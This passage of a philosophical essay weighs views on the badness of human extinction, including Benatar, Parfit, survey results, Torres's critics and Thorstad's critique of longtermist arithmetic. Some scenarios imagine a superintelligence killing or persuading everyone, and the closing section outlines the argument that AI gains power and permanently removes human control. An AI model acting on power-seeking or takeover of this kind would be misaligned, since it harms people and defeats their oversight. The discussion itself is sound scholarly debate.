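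Benatar can defend the asymmetry between pain and pleasure by appealing to ordinary judgments. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony, but few think couples have a duty to conceive a child who is certain to be happy. We also feel sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but we do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

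Critics can ask why pain and pleasure need different rules. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad because nobody misses it, the absence of pain would seem not to be good, because nobody is relieved by it. Non-existence would then have no advantage over a happy life. Benatar's argument also implies that never existing is better than lives almost anyone would be glad to have, and he accepts this even for a life that is completely blissful except for one pinprick. For most readers that is a strong reason to reject the asymmetry, particularly since the duty not to create a tormented child has a simpler explanation, which is that the child would suffer.

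Pro-extinctionists also have arguments that don't depend on the asymmetry. Arthur Schopenhauer thought that life swings between need and boredom and that it would have been better if Earth had been as lifeless as the Moon, although he never explicitly called for humanity to end. Some environmentalists want humans gone for the sake of other species. Most pro-extinctionists insist that nobody may kill or coerce people to bring about extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people only to stop having children. The Gaia Liberation Front, which advocates killing everyone, is one of very few exceptions.

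### One extinction in three versions

Suppose an ASI uses honest arguments to convince everyone that Benatar is right, and people freely stop having children. About 120 years later, the last person dies of old age. Torres thinks this is unlikely but not impossible.

Equivalence theorists don't object to extinction through voluntary childlessness, because they think that if it isn't bad for one couple to remain childless, it isn't bad for all couples to do so. They would object if the ASI had manipulated people, or if the final generation had a miserable old age with nobody young enough to look after it. Because of the second problem, Benatar suggests that some people might be justified in having children to make the decline more gradual. Further-loss theorists regard even the gentlest version as a tragedy, and Sidgwick would call it a crime, while pro-extinctionists think it is close to the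 best thing that could happen.

Suppose the ASI kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists disagree about whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it doesn't, since the dead no longer exist to be harmed. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him must apparently conclude that this extinction would not be bad. That conclusion is hard to accept, so equivalence theorists can't simply argue that extinction leaves nobody to harm, since that applies to the dead as well as to people who never live. A better argument is that people who die lose years they would otherwise have had, whereas people who never exist have nothing to lose. Equivalence theorists who accept this argument can say that instant extinction would be very bad because it would involve eight billion early deaths.

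Further-loss theorists would count the lost future as a harm in addition to those deaths. Benatar would condemn the killing, because he accepts extinction only if people stop reproducing ("dying-extinction"), not if they are killed ("killing-extinction"). He would still think the empty world that followed was an improvement.

In the violent version, the ASI attacks with drones and engineered diseases while food supplies and governments collapse. Nearly everyone in all three camps thinks this would be horrific and that we should try to prevent it, but they disagree about why. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who took Parfit's side, wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". They thought the worst thing was the absence of future generations. Torres notes that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since.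 Some further-loss theorists would also want to know whether the ASI counts as humanity's successor before they call the event an extinction.

The disagreement affects how to spend money. Suppose a donor can either cut the risk of a disaster that kills half of humanity or cut, by the same amount, the risk of one that kills everyone. If only deaths count, the second option is worth twice as much, so the donor should choose the first if it costs a third as much. A longtermist who thinks the loss of the future is a thousand times worse than the deaths should still choose the second.

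### Two tests for the equivalence view

The argument that extinction has no victims seems to rest on the principle that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Parfit spent years attacking that principle. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit supposes that the same people would have lived whether or not the technician checked the tank. The technician has plainly harmed the victims, although none of them existed when the tank went unchecked.

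Suppose a country chooses a cheap, dangerous energy policy. The policy changes where people work, whom they marry and when they conceive. After two centuries, everyone alive there would never have existed under the safe policy. A leak then kills thousands of these people. If their lives were worth living until then, the policy did not make them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the country chose badly, and if they are right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. The equivalence theorist can then no longer argue that Being Extinct must be harmless because it has no victims.

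The energy case differs from extinction because there will be people under either policy, and the question is how well they will live, not whether there will be any. We can hold that if there are going to be people, it is better for them to live well, and deny that this gives us a reason to make sure there are people. Similarly, you should keep the promises you make, but you needn't make more of them just so that you can keep them. The non-identity problem therefore does not refute the equivalence view, though it does take away the simplest argument for it.

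In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object more directly to Finneron-Burns and to Johann Frick, who defends a related view. Both assume that non-existence can't harm merely possible people, and infer that such people have no claim on us to bring them into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that neither moral theory rules out such claims. But if possible people have these claims, every childless couple is refusing a vast number of them. Anyone who accepts the claims has to explain why the couple is doing nothing wrong, perhaps because the couple's own interests outweigh those claims.

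Arguments like Benatar's also challenge equivalence theorists. Every future generation will include some people whose lives are miserable throughout. If misery counts against creating people and happiness never counts in favour, extinction seems better than continuing. To treat Being Extinct as neutral, an equivalence theorist has to explain why preventing this misery doesn't make extinction better. One way is to say that the happiness of some future people can offset the misery of others without ever giving us a reason to create anyone. That is consistent, but much less obvious than the claim that people who never exist can't be harmed.

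The other test is a case of voluntary extinction in which the last generation is content, machines look after it well, and everyone dies peacefully. On an equivalence view nothing has gone wrong, yet many people will feel that something has. Equivalence theorists can attribute part of this feeling to a failure of imagination, since we may picture a lonely survivor even though we are told that the last people are happy. They have more trouble explaining why some people who understand the case still wish that somebody would go on playing Bach. That wish is some evidence for a further loss of the kind Scheffler describes. It is much weaker evidence for the total view, since hardly anyone who has the wish is thinking about quantities of happiness.

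### What people say in surveys

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

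In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this basic version gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth stated that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with Americans, and parts of it with Oxford students and with people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

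| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential-risk supporters (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct, but the result doesn't show that three quarters of the British public are equivalence theorists. With a world population of eight billion, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the 100% catastrophe kills another 1.6 billion. If badness is proportional to the number of deaths, the difference between 80% and 100% is greater only if losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought losing the future was as bad as four billion deaths would therefore not count as finding extinction uniquely bad.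 The basic version identifies only people who share something like Parfit's estimate of the loss, so it doesn't distinguish people who believe in a moderate loss from people who believe in none.

The ranking question also screened people out. In the basic version, 34 of the 99 Oxford students gave a different order and were not asked the second question. That group would have included anyone who thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive, so the percentages leave out pro-extinctionists.

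Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, and that they might come closer to Parfit's view if they thought harder. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The zebra results and the effect of the reminder also fit this explanation. The sterilisation results fit it less well, since the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. Even after a reminder that extinction would leave humanity with no future, 61% of the Americans still thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater. Since they had not overlooked the future, they may have cared more about the deaths.

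The utopian version is the hardest for equivalence theorists to explain. About three quarters of British participants and two thirds of Americans thought that losing a wonderful future was worse than billions of deaths. But the description also said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost, so the result doesn't show whether people cared about future happiness or about culture. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the same people gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is barely above the midpoint and only weakly supports the total view.

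Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work, and shares one author with the earlier experiments. The researchers asked people whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Across the three samples, 21% to 27% said neither and 6% to 9% said good. On average, people thought extinction would be worse if painful, but they tended to think it bad even if nobody suffered. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

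These answers suggest that many people see extinction as a loss beyond the deaths it involves, but don't draw longtermist conclusions from this. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Neither survey covered voluntary extinction, since sterilisation by catastrophe is not a choice. Whether the majority is right also can't be determined by a survey.

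### Vilaça's reply and Torres's own view

Murilo Vilaça, of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, thinks Torres's framework does less than Torres claims. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres accuses philosophers and bioethicists of neglecting the subject but doesn't review their work. He found 259 results on Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". He also objects that Torres declares a consensus based on very few references and doesn't explain why these three positions are the main ones.

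Torres should have surveyed the literature better, but a count of search results is not a survey, and Vilaça names no earlier work that already does what Torres claims to do. The choice of three positions is easy to defend, because Being Extinct can make things worse, make them better or make no difference, and each position takes one of those options. Vilaça could have made a stronger case against the claimed consensus. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants pictured extinction as a catastrophe full of suffering, yet about three in ten did not call it bad. Some of them may have thought that the suffering was bad but that something else outweighed it, which Torres's wording allows, but Torres still needs evidence for the claim that "nearly everyone" agrees.

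Vilaça also objects to the imaginary ASI. He worries that vivid, exotic threats draw attention from better-supported ones, and wants people to allocate their limited worry according to evidence. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it doesn't weaken Torres's argument. Torres uses the ASI to find out what people value, says outright that they are sceptical of AI doom, and could have used a plague instead. Finally, Vilaça objects to a footnote in which Torres associates a paper Vilaça co-wrote with "digital eugenics". The paper asks whether, if extinction were imminent and unavoidable, leaving non-biological successors would be better than doing nothing. Vilaça is right that this is not a proposal to replace humanity.

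In the same article, Torres claims to be "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist" who wants to prevent catastrophes because of the mass suffering and death they would cause. Torres sees nothing wrong with everyone freely choosing to be childless, even if humanity ends as a result. They deny being a pro-extinctionist, but have some sympathy with all three arguments for pro-extinctionism that they discuss, which are based on pessimism about life in general, the actual state of the world, and the environment. They are also sympathetic to some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism".

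Torres has also tentatively agreed with Schopenhauer that it would have been best if we had never existed. This doesn't commit them to wanting humanity to end, because whether humanity should have begun is a separate question from what we owe to people who are already alive. Opponents who treat the remark as a wish for everyone's death ignore Torres's clear opposition to any extinction that involves killing.

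The remark strains the equivalence view, though. Torres describes themselves as an "empirical pessimist", someone who thinks the world is in fact very bad, though they allow that they could be wrong. They cite a long list of miseries, including about 440,000 murders a year and 1.2 billion people in acute poverty. A reviewer of the article pointed out that things may still be improving if the number of people who are well off is growing too. Torres answered that suffering counts for more than happiness. If it counts for so much more that the world is bad overall, and if that is unlikely to change, then a peaceful end to humanity would be an improvement, as pro-extinctionists say, whereas an equivalence theorist has to say it would make no difference. Torres can avoid the conflict by hoping that the future will be better than the present, or by admitting, as they come close to doing, that the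 equivalence view is only part of what they believe.

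## How possible future people come to outweigh the living

On the total view, the loss from extinction grows with the number of people who would otherwise have lived, and some estimates of that number far exceed Carl Sagan's 500 trillion. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with a billion people alive at any one time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion.

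The largest estimates, as Torres describes them, assume that conscious people will live beyond Earth in simulations run on planet-sized computers, powered by structures that surround stars and capture their energy. Such computers might hold 10⁴⁵ people per century in our galaxy and at least 10⁵⁸ people in the universe.

Nobody can rule out extinction, so longtermists multiply the number of lives at stake by how much an action changes the probability of extinction. In Bostrom's example, an action lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸). With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, it saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the same action saves 80 expected lives. The table gives the action's value under several estimates of the future population.

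| Estimate | Future lives | Expected lives saved by a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, smallest estimate | 10¹⁴ | 1 million |
| Sagan, ten million years on Earth | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 million |
| Bostrom, a billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 10 billion |
| Bostrom, digital minds across the universe | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁵⁰ |

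Mistakes are easy to miss in numbers this large. In Current Affairs, Torres quotes Bostrom's claim that, given a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives, lowering the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth a hundred billion times a billion (10²⁰) lives. The figures as Torres gives them multiply to 10³², a trillion times more. This doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusion, because either number outweighs everything else.

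### Poverty, climate change and disasters with survivors

Torres objects that beside numbers like these, almost nothing that happens to living people counts. Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting one ten-trillionth of the 10²³ biological humans who, by Bostrom's estimate, could exist if we settled the galaxies around us. That fraction is ten billion people, so a longtermist should apparently help them and leave the billion in poverty. Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as writing that we can often begin by ignoring an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, since "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers".

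Peter Singer, who once sided with Parfit about extinction, later shared some of this worry. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warned that viewing every current problem except extinction through the lens of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing". He also feared that this lens could justify extreme means.

Critics often cite a sentence from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) about disasters such as the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS: for humankind as a whole, "even the worst of these catastrophes are mere ripples". Bostrom was arguing that experience has not prepared us for existential risks, because people learned to cope with familiar disasters by trial and error, and nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He calls the events tragic in the same sentence. Earlier, he says that a risk humanity could recover from may still be unacceptable,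 and gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years.

The context shows that Bostrom isn't indifferent, but the ranking remains. In his next sentence, he says that these catastrophes have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That may be true, but it makes a genocide look small only to someone who already thinks the total is what matters. Torres quotes another of his phrases, that the collapse of civilisation might be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", without the following line, where Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

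Climate change is the critics' main example, because it may kill and displace millions without wiping out humanity. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and has funded research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming causes more warming and cannot be controlled. That classification is defensible under Bostrom's definition, but Torres thinks it encourages complacency, and claimed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that nobody can read longtermists on the subject without getting a "rosy picture of the climate crisis".

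The two sources Torres relied on don't support that. One, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says climate change could destabilise society, destroy ecosystems and put millions of people into poverty. The other, by the researcher John Halstead, calls it one of the most important problems in the world. Torres has better evidence in a passage where Bostrom says that moderate warming would be a huge harm, but that other influences on economic growth this century will completely swamp its economic effects. World output is a poor measure of this harm. Torres mentions that climate change may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050. Those people could lose everything without changing world output much.

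Some critics object because they care about the distant future. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech obsessed long termism* calls for people to think about the world in a thousand years, when on present trends most of its ice will have melted. It argues that longtermists have taken over the term "long termism" without taking climate breakdown seriously.

Longtermists reply that they are asking where one more dollar would do the most good. In 2021 they estimated philanthropic spending on climate at $5–9 billion a year, with hundreds of billions more from governments and business, compared with about $200 million a year for longtermist causes. This is a good defence of a donor who funds work on pandemics rather than solar panels. Many longtermists add that society should spend more on climate change, partly because of the suffering it will cause soon. They can't derive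 that reason from a calculation that treats near-term effects as tie-breakers, so they must also hold some other moral view.

On longtermists' own figures, climate change is an enormous problem, but mostly for different reasons than Torres's. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Toby Ord estimates, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the expected loss is 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population. A billion deaths from heat and famine would add only one ten-thousandth to that figure. The calculation therefore gives people a strong reason to fight climate change, but the people it is likely to kill account for almost none of that reason.

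### Rich countries, and people as containers

The critics' most damaging quotation comes from Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He reasoned that saving a life has further effects, which may be larger in rich countries because people there innovate and produce more. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

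Torres replies that many countries are poor because richer ones colonised and exploited them, so Beckstead's reasoning would penalise the victims a second time. Torres also says this reasoning supports white supremacy, in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whether or not anyone intends it.

Defenders point out that Beckstead regards all lives as equally valuable in themselves, and was comparing their effects on other people. They also stress the words "other things being equal". If saving a life costs a hundred times as much in a rich country as in a poor one, a donor should prefer the rich country only if the wider benefits are more than a hundred times larger. Beckstead pledged half his after-tax income to fighting poverty in the developing world. He writes in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*,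 an outline of the dissertation, that health in poor countries becomes more pressing if readers significantly relax his moral assumptions.

These replies show that Beckstead did not want charities to abandon the poor. But his reasoning still implies that if two rescues cost the same, the rescuer should consider how productive each person's country is. Most people accept this kind of reasoning in some cases, such as giving doctors and nurses the first vaccines in an epidemic. They would find it much harder to accept as a rule about nationality, and that difference is hard to explain on any view that counts all indirect effects equally.

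A more general objection is that longtermists treat people as containers for value. Torres says that for a total utilitarian, people matter because they hold value, so making more happy people is a way of making more value. Torres illustrates this with a choice between two buttons, one of which saves a million living people. The other cuts extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ when 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, which comes to a million expected lives. Torres claims that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

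Defenders of the total view can reply that two outcomes can be equally valuable without our being equally obliged to bring them about. Others say that utilitarians want there to be happiness because it is good for someone, so their concern is ultimately for people. That may well describe utilitarians' motives, but under the total view, apart from the grief, it is equally good if someone lives another forty happy years or dies and is replaced by a new person with forty equally happy years. Most people would think the person who died had lost something that the new person's birth didn't make up for.

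A longtermist can agree and still keep most of the argument. Suppose that creating a life is worth a thousandth as much as saving one. Bostrom's hundred million expected lives then count as much as 100,000 actual lives, still far more than the 80 expected lives among people now alive. To make the two equal, a critic has to say that a possible life counts for less than a millionth of an actual one. Equivalence theorists accept this because they think possible lives count for nothing, but people with more moderate views may not want to.

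Longtermists also reply that they respect rights and are unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and MacAskill claim that their conclusion follows from a much broader set of views than total utilitarianism. Rights restrict what people may do to one another for the sake of the future, but they don't protect the poor from neglect unless the poor have a right to aid. Moral uncertainty may not help either. Someone who gives the total view a 1% chance of being true, and multiplies that chance by the value at stake if it is true, still counts Bostrom's action as worth a million lives. If they instead divide their money in proportion to their confidence in each theory, they spend only 1% of it according to the total view. That would protect other causes well, but only because the number of possible future lives would no longer affect how much money each theory receives.

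Singer's solution is to choose ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now. In the version of his column that Common Dreams (2021) reprinted, he says that if we do live at a decisive moment, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to be useful as almost anything else. He offers no evidence for this, and building schools is very unlikely to be the best way to prevent an engineered pandemic. Some work, such as vaccine research, does serve both purposes. Such work can be justified without appealing to future generations if it saves enough living people for the money.

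### Thorstad's objection to the sum

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximise expected value and that future lives count fully, assumptions that other critics attack. He then asks whether the best ways of reducing existential risk are astronomically valuable if the risk is as high as many longtermists believe. Ord puts the risk at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by then. According to *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023), people often assume that such pessimism strengthens the case for action.

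In Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

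Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we gain v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

Thorstad's appendix reaches the same result by subtracting the value of the world without the action from its value with the action. The risk r cancels out because, when the risk is high, an action that cuts it by a given fraction is more likely to save us but saves a shorter future. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises our chance of survival by two percentage points and saves a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises our chance by only 0.2 points but saves a future worth 50v, again for a gain of 0.1v.

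In this model, Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives falls to 50. With a billion people on Earth, a century contains a billion lives, so at 20% risk per century the expected future after surviving this one is five billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 of them. Bostrom's figure is higher because he assumes that if we avoid the catastrophe, humanity survives for all ten million centuries. His multiplication would be correct if he meant a cut in the total risk over all time, as a defender could say, but nobody knows how to protect people ten million centuries from now. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues more generally that common errors in such calculations make the estimates far too high.

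Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the astronomical figure. Measuring cuts in percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist, because a cut of a tenth of a point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%. At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain five-ninths of v. He also considers cases where later centuries are more valuable. At the same level of risk, a 10% cut this century gains 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions.

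At 20% risk per century, the model gives the future infinite expected value if the value of a century grows by 25% or more each century forever. Thorstad answers that such growth cannot last. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He is surely right about economic output, and a longtermist who relies on endless growth in wellbeing has to explain where it would come from.

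Even a modest gain can be worth paying for. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would avert 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI. If the total risk is 20% per century and a century holds ten billion lives, that spending would save 500,000 expected lives, or 0.05 per $100, twice as many as bednets. If the AI risk is 5%, the figure AI researchers gave in the survey, it would save 2.5 per $100, a hundred times as many as bednets. These figures all depend on the guess about what $1 billion can do. But with the same guess and the original 0.1% risk, Greaves and MacAskill's method gave at least 100 lives per $100, and a trillion on their larger estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be well worth funding, but disputes that it is far more valuable than everything else.

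### Whether the dangerous period will end

Longtermists can restore the large numbers by arguing that we live in a "time of perils", when existential risk is high but will fall very low if we survive. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. A safe future is then worth about 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises our chance of reaching that future by two percentage points, so the gain is about 200v.

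The gain falls quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer, since we might survive this century and die in the next. The table below shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk is 20% per century throughout the period. The first column of values comes from Thorstad's formula, and the others match his table.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
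|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give that value for 0.01%. He explains the pattern by comparing two risks to your own life. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and could expect a long life afterwards, you would try hard to survive the weekend. If you faced the same daily risk for a whole year, you would do better to enjoy the time you had.

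Pessimism can still help the longtermist in one case, where the danger ends with this century. The higher the present risk, the more is gained by cutting it by 10%, because the safe future that follows is the same size whatever the present risk. Someone who thinks that ASI will probably kill everyone soon, but that humanity will be safe if it survives, therefore escapes Thorstad's argument, though they need a reason to expect that safety.

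Carl Sagan hoped that our wisdom would catch up with our power. Ord develops the idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail. He argues that unity would make existential risk at most about twenty times more important to a government responsible for 5% of the world's people, because it would have only twenty times as many people to protect. This argument seems hasty, because most countries are much smaller than that, and a united world would also have no rival states to race each other or fight a nuclear war. But neither Ord nor Sagan explains why we should expect such unity within a century or two, and it would come too late if it took much longer.

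Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should put more labour and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer others to pay. Longtermists themselves complain that the world spends less on preventing extinction than on ice cream, so this last objection is hard for them to dismiss.

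The hope that settling other planets will make us safe has the least support. It would protect us against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A Martian colony would probably not stop an ASI that could take over Earth.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for AI safety, which is that AI itself could end the period of danger. Bostrom has suggested that a friendly superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks and reduce many human-made ones, and Tallinn says that if we get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable". But for the later risk to be 0.01% per century, this protection would have to last around a million years on average, and nobody has evidence about machines or institutions over such periods. A system powerful enough to stop anyone from ever destroying the world might also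 resemble the permanent dictatorship that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. The argument isn't hopeless, but it makes the astronomical case for AI safety depend on AI greatly reducing other risks, as well as on AI being dangerous.

A longtermist doesn't have to be confident about any of this. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 2.1v, twenty-one times what it is worth if risk certainly stays constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar argument using two estimates of a constant yearly extinction risk. At 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. If the two are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, most of which comes from the optimistic estimate.

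The reply also quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. But even odds of lasting that long require an average extinction risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. At 0.01% per century, the chance is effectively zero. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives depend on a future that safe, though Beckstead may be right that we shouldn't rule it out.

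### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Longtermists face the charge of fanaticism if unlikely but enormous futures dominate their expected-value calculations. Suppose you can either save a million people for certain or take an action with a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of securing 10⁵⁸ lives. The second option is worth 10¹⁸ expected lives, so someone who maximises expected value must choose it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same would be true however many people the first option saved, as long as the imagined future was large enough.

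The best reply is that an AI catastrophe is no long shot if its chance is anything like 5%, even though each donor can do very little to prevent it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If donors ignored every probability below one in a billion, ten million people who might each have given $100 would give nothing, when together they could have raised $1 billion. Voters would stay at home for similar reasons. We therefore can't avoid fanaticism just by ignoring small probabilities.

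This reply justifies small contributions to solving a likely problem, but it doesn't justify letting the interests of 10⁵⁸ simulated people determine what we do merely because we can't show that such people are impossible. A longtermist can concede that and argue from a few hundred years of human life instead, but then AI safety has to be weighed against other good causes by the same standards.

Bostrom himself points out in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that the universe may well contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If it does, nothing we do changes the total, and theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters how we act. Because we have no independent way to check the answers, the failure of addition at infinity is a reason to distrust it as the numbers grow, though not proof that it fails at 10¹⁶.

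The Prindle Institute (2022) offers a gentler response to fanaticism. If just societies and good values leave future people better able to handle crises, then for many of us the best way to help the future is to improve the present, which requires no extreme sacrifice. Like Singer's advice, this works only if what helps present people also helps future people. Someone who found that neglecting the poor lowered extinction risk would still face the original problem.

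### Not knowing what our actions will do

Critics also doubt that we can know whether an action helps the distant future. Even delaying a stranger for a minute may change who is alive in a few centuries, like the energy policy in Parfit's example. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness. When we delay the stranger, we may be able to ignore these effects, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.

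It is harder to know what to do when we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Research on asteroid deflection might save us or give someone a weapon. Safety research might make AI less dangerous, or it might make AI more useful and attract money that speeds up its development. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, says MacAskill should have made more use of the idea of cluelessness. The reviewer thinks advice such as promoting the Golden Rule is a platitude, and asks how good values established now would survive future equivalents of Nazism and Stalinism.

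Torres objects that we can't foresee the world a thousand years from now, and longtermists can answer this best in the case of extinction. MacAskill judges an action partly by its persistence, meaning how long its effects last. Most effects fade or become impossible to trace, but if humanity dies out this century, it will still be extinct in a million years. A longtermist therefore needs to know only whether an action makes extinction less likely in the coming decades and whether the future it protects would be good on the whole, not what life will be like in the year 3000. This is a strong reply to Torres but a weak one to the reviewer's doubts about spreading values.

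Critics who prefer bednets face a similar problem, since saving children from malaria also affects population, economic growth and technology for centuries. They can reasonably say that unforeseeable effects should not count, but then longtermists could also ignore most of the unforeseeable effects of their own work. Longtermists would still have to consider that safety research might speed up dangerous AI, because that effect is foreseeable even if its size is not. If the research does raise the risk of extinction, the harm grows with the number of people who might have lived.

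## Whether AI is a likely cause of human extinction

The usual argument that AI will cause human extinction has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to improve AI. Each generation builds a better one, and machines soon far surpass people.
2. The goals of these machines differ from ours.
3. Power helps to achieve almost any goal, so the machines try to gain it.
4. They succeed, and people permanently lose control.

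People might survive losing control of AI, so the claim that it would cause extinction needs a further reason. Émile Torres gives a common one in the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. We could die as a side effect of an AI's actions, like ants whose colony is in the way of a new road.

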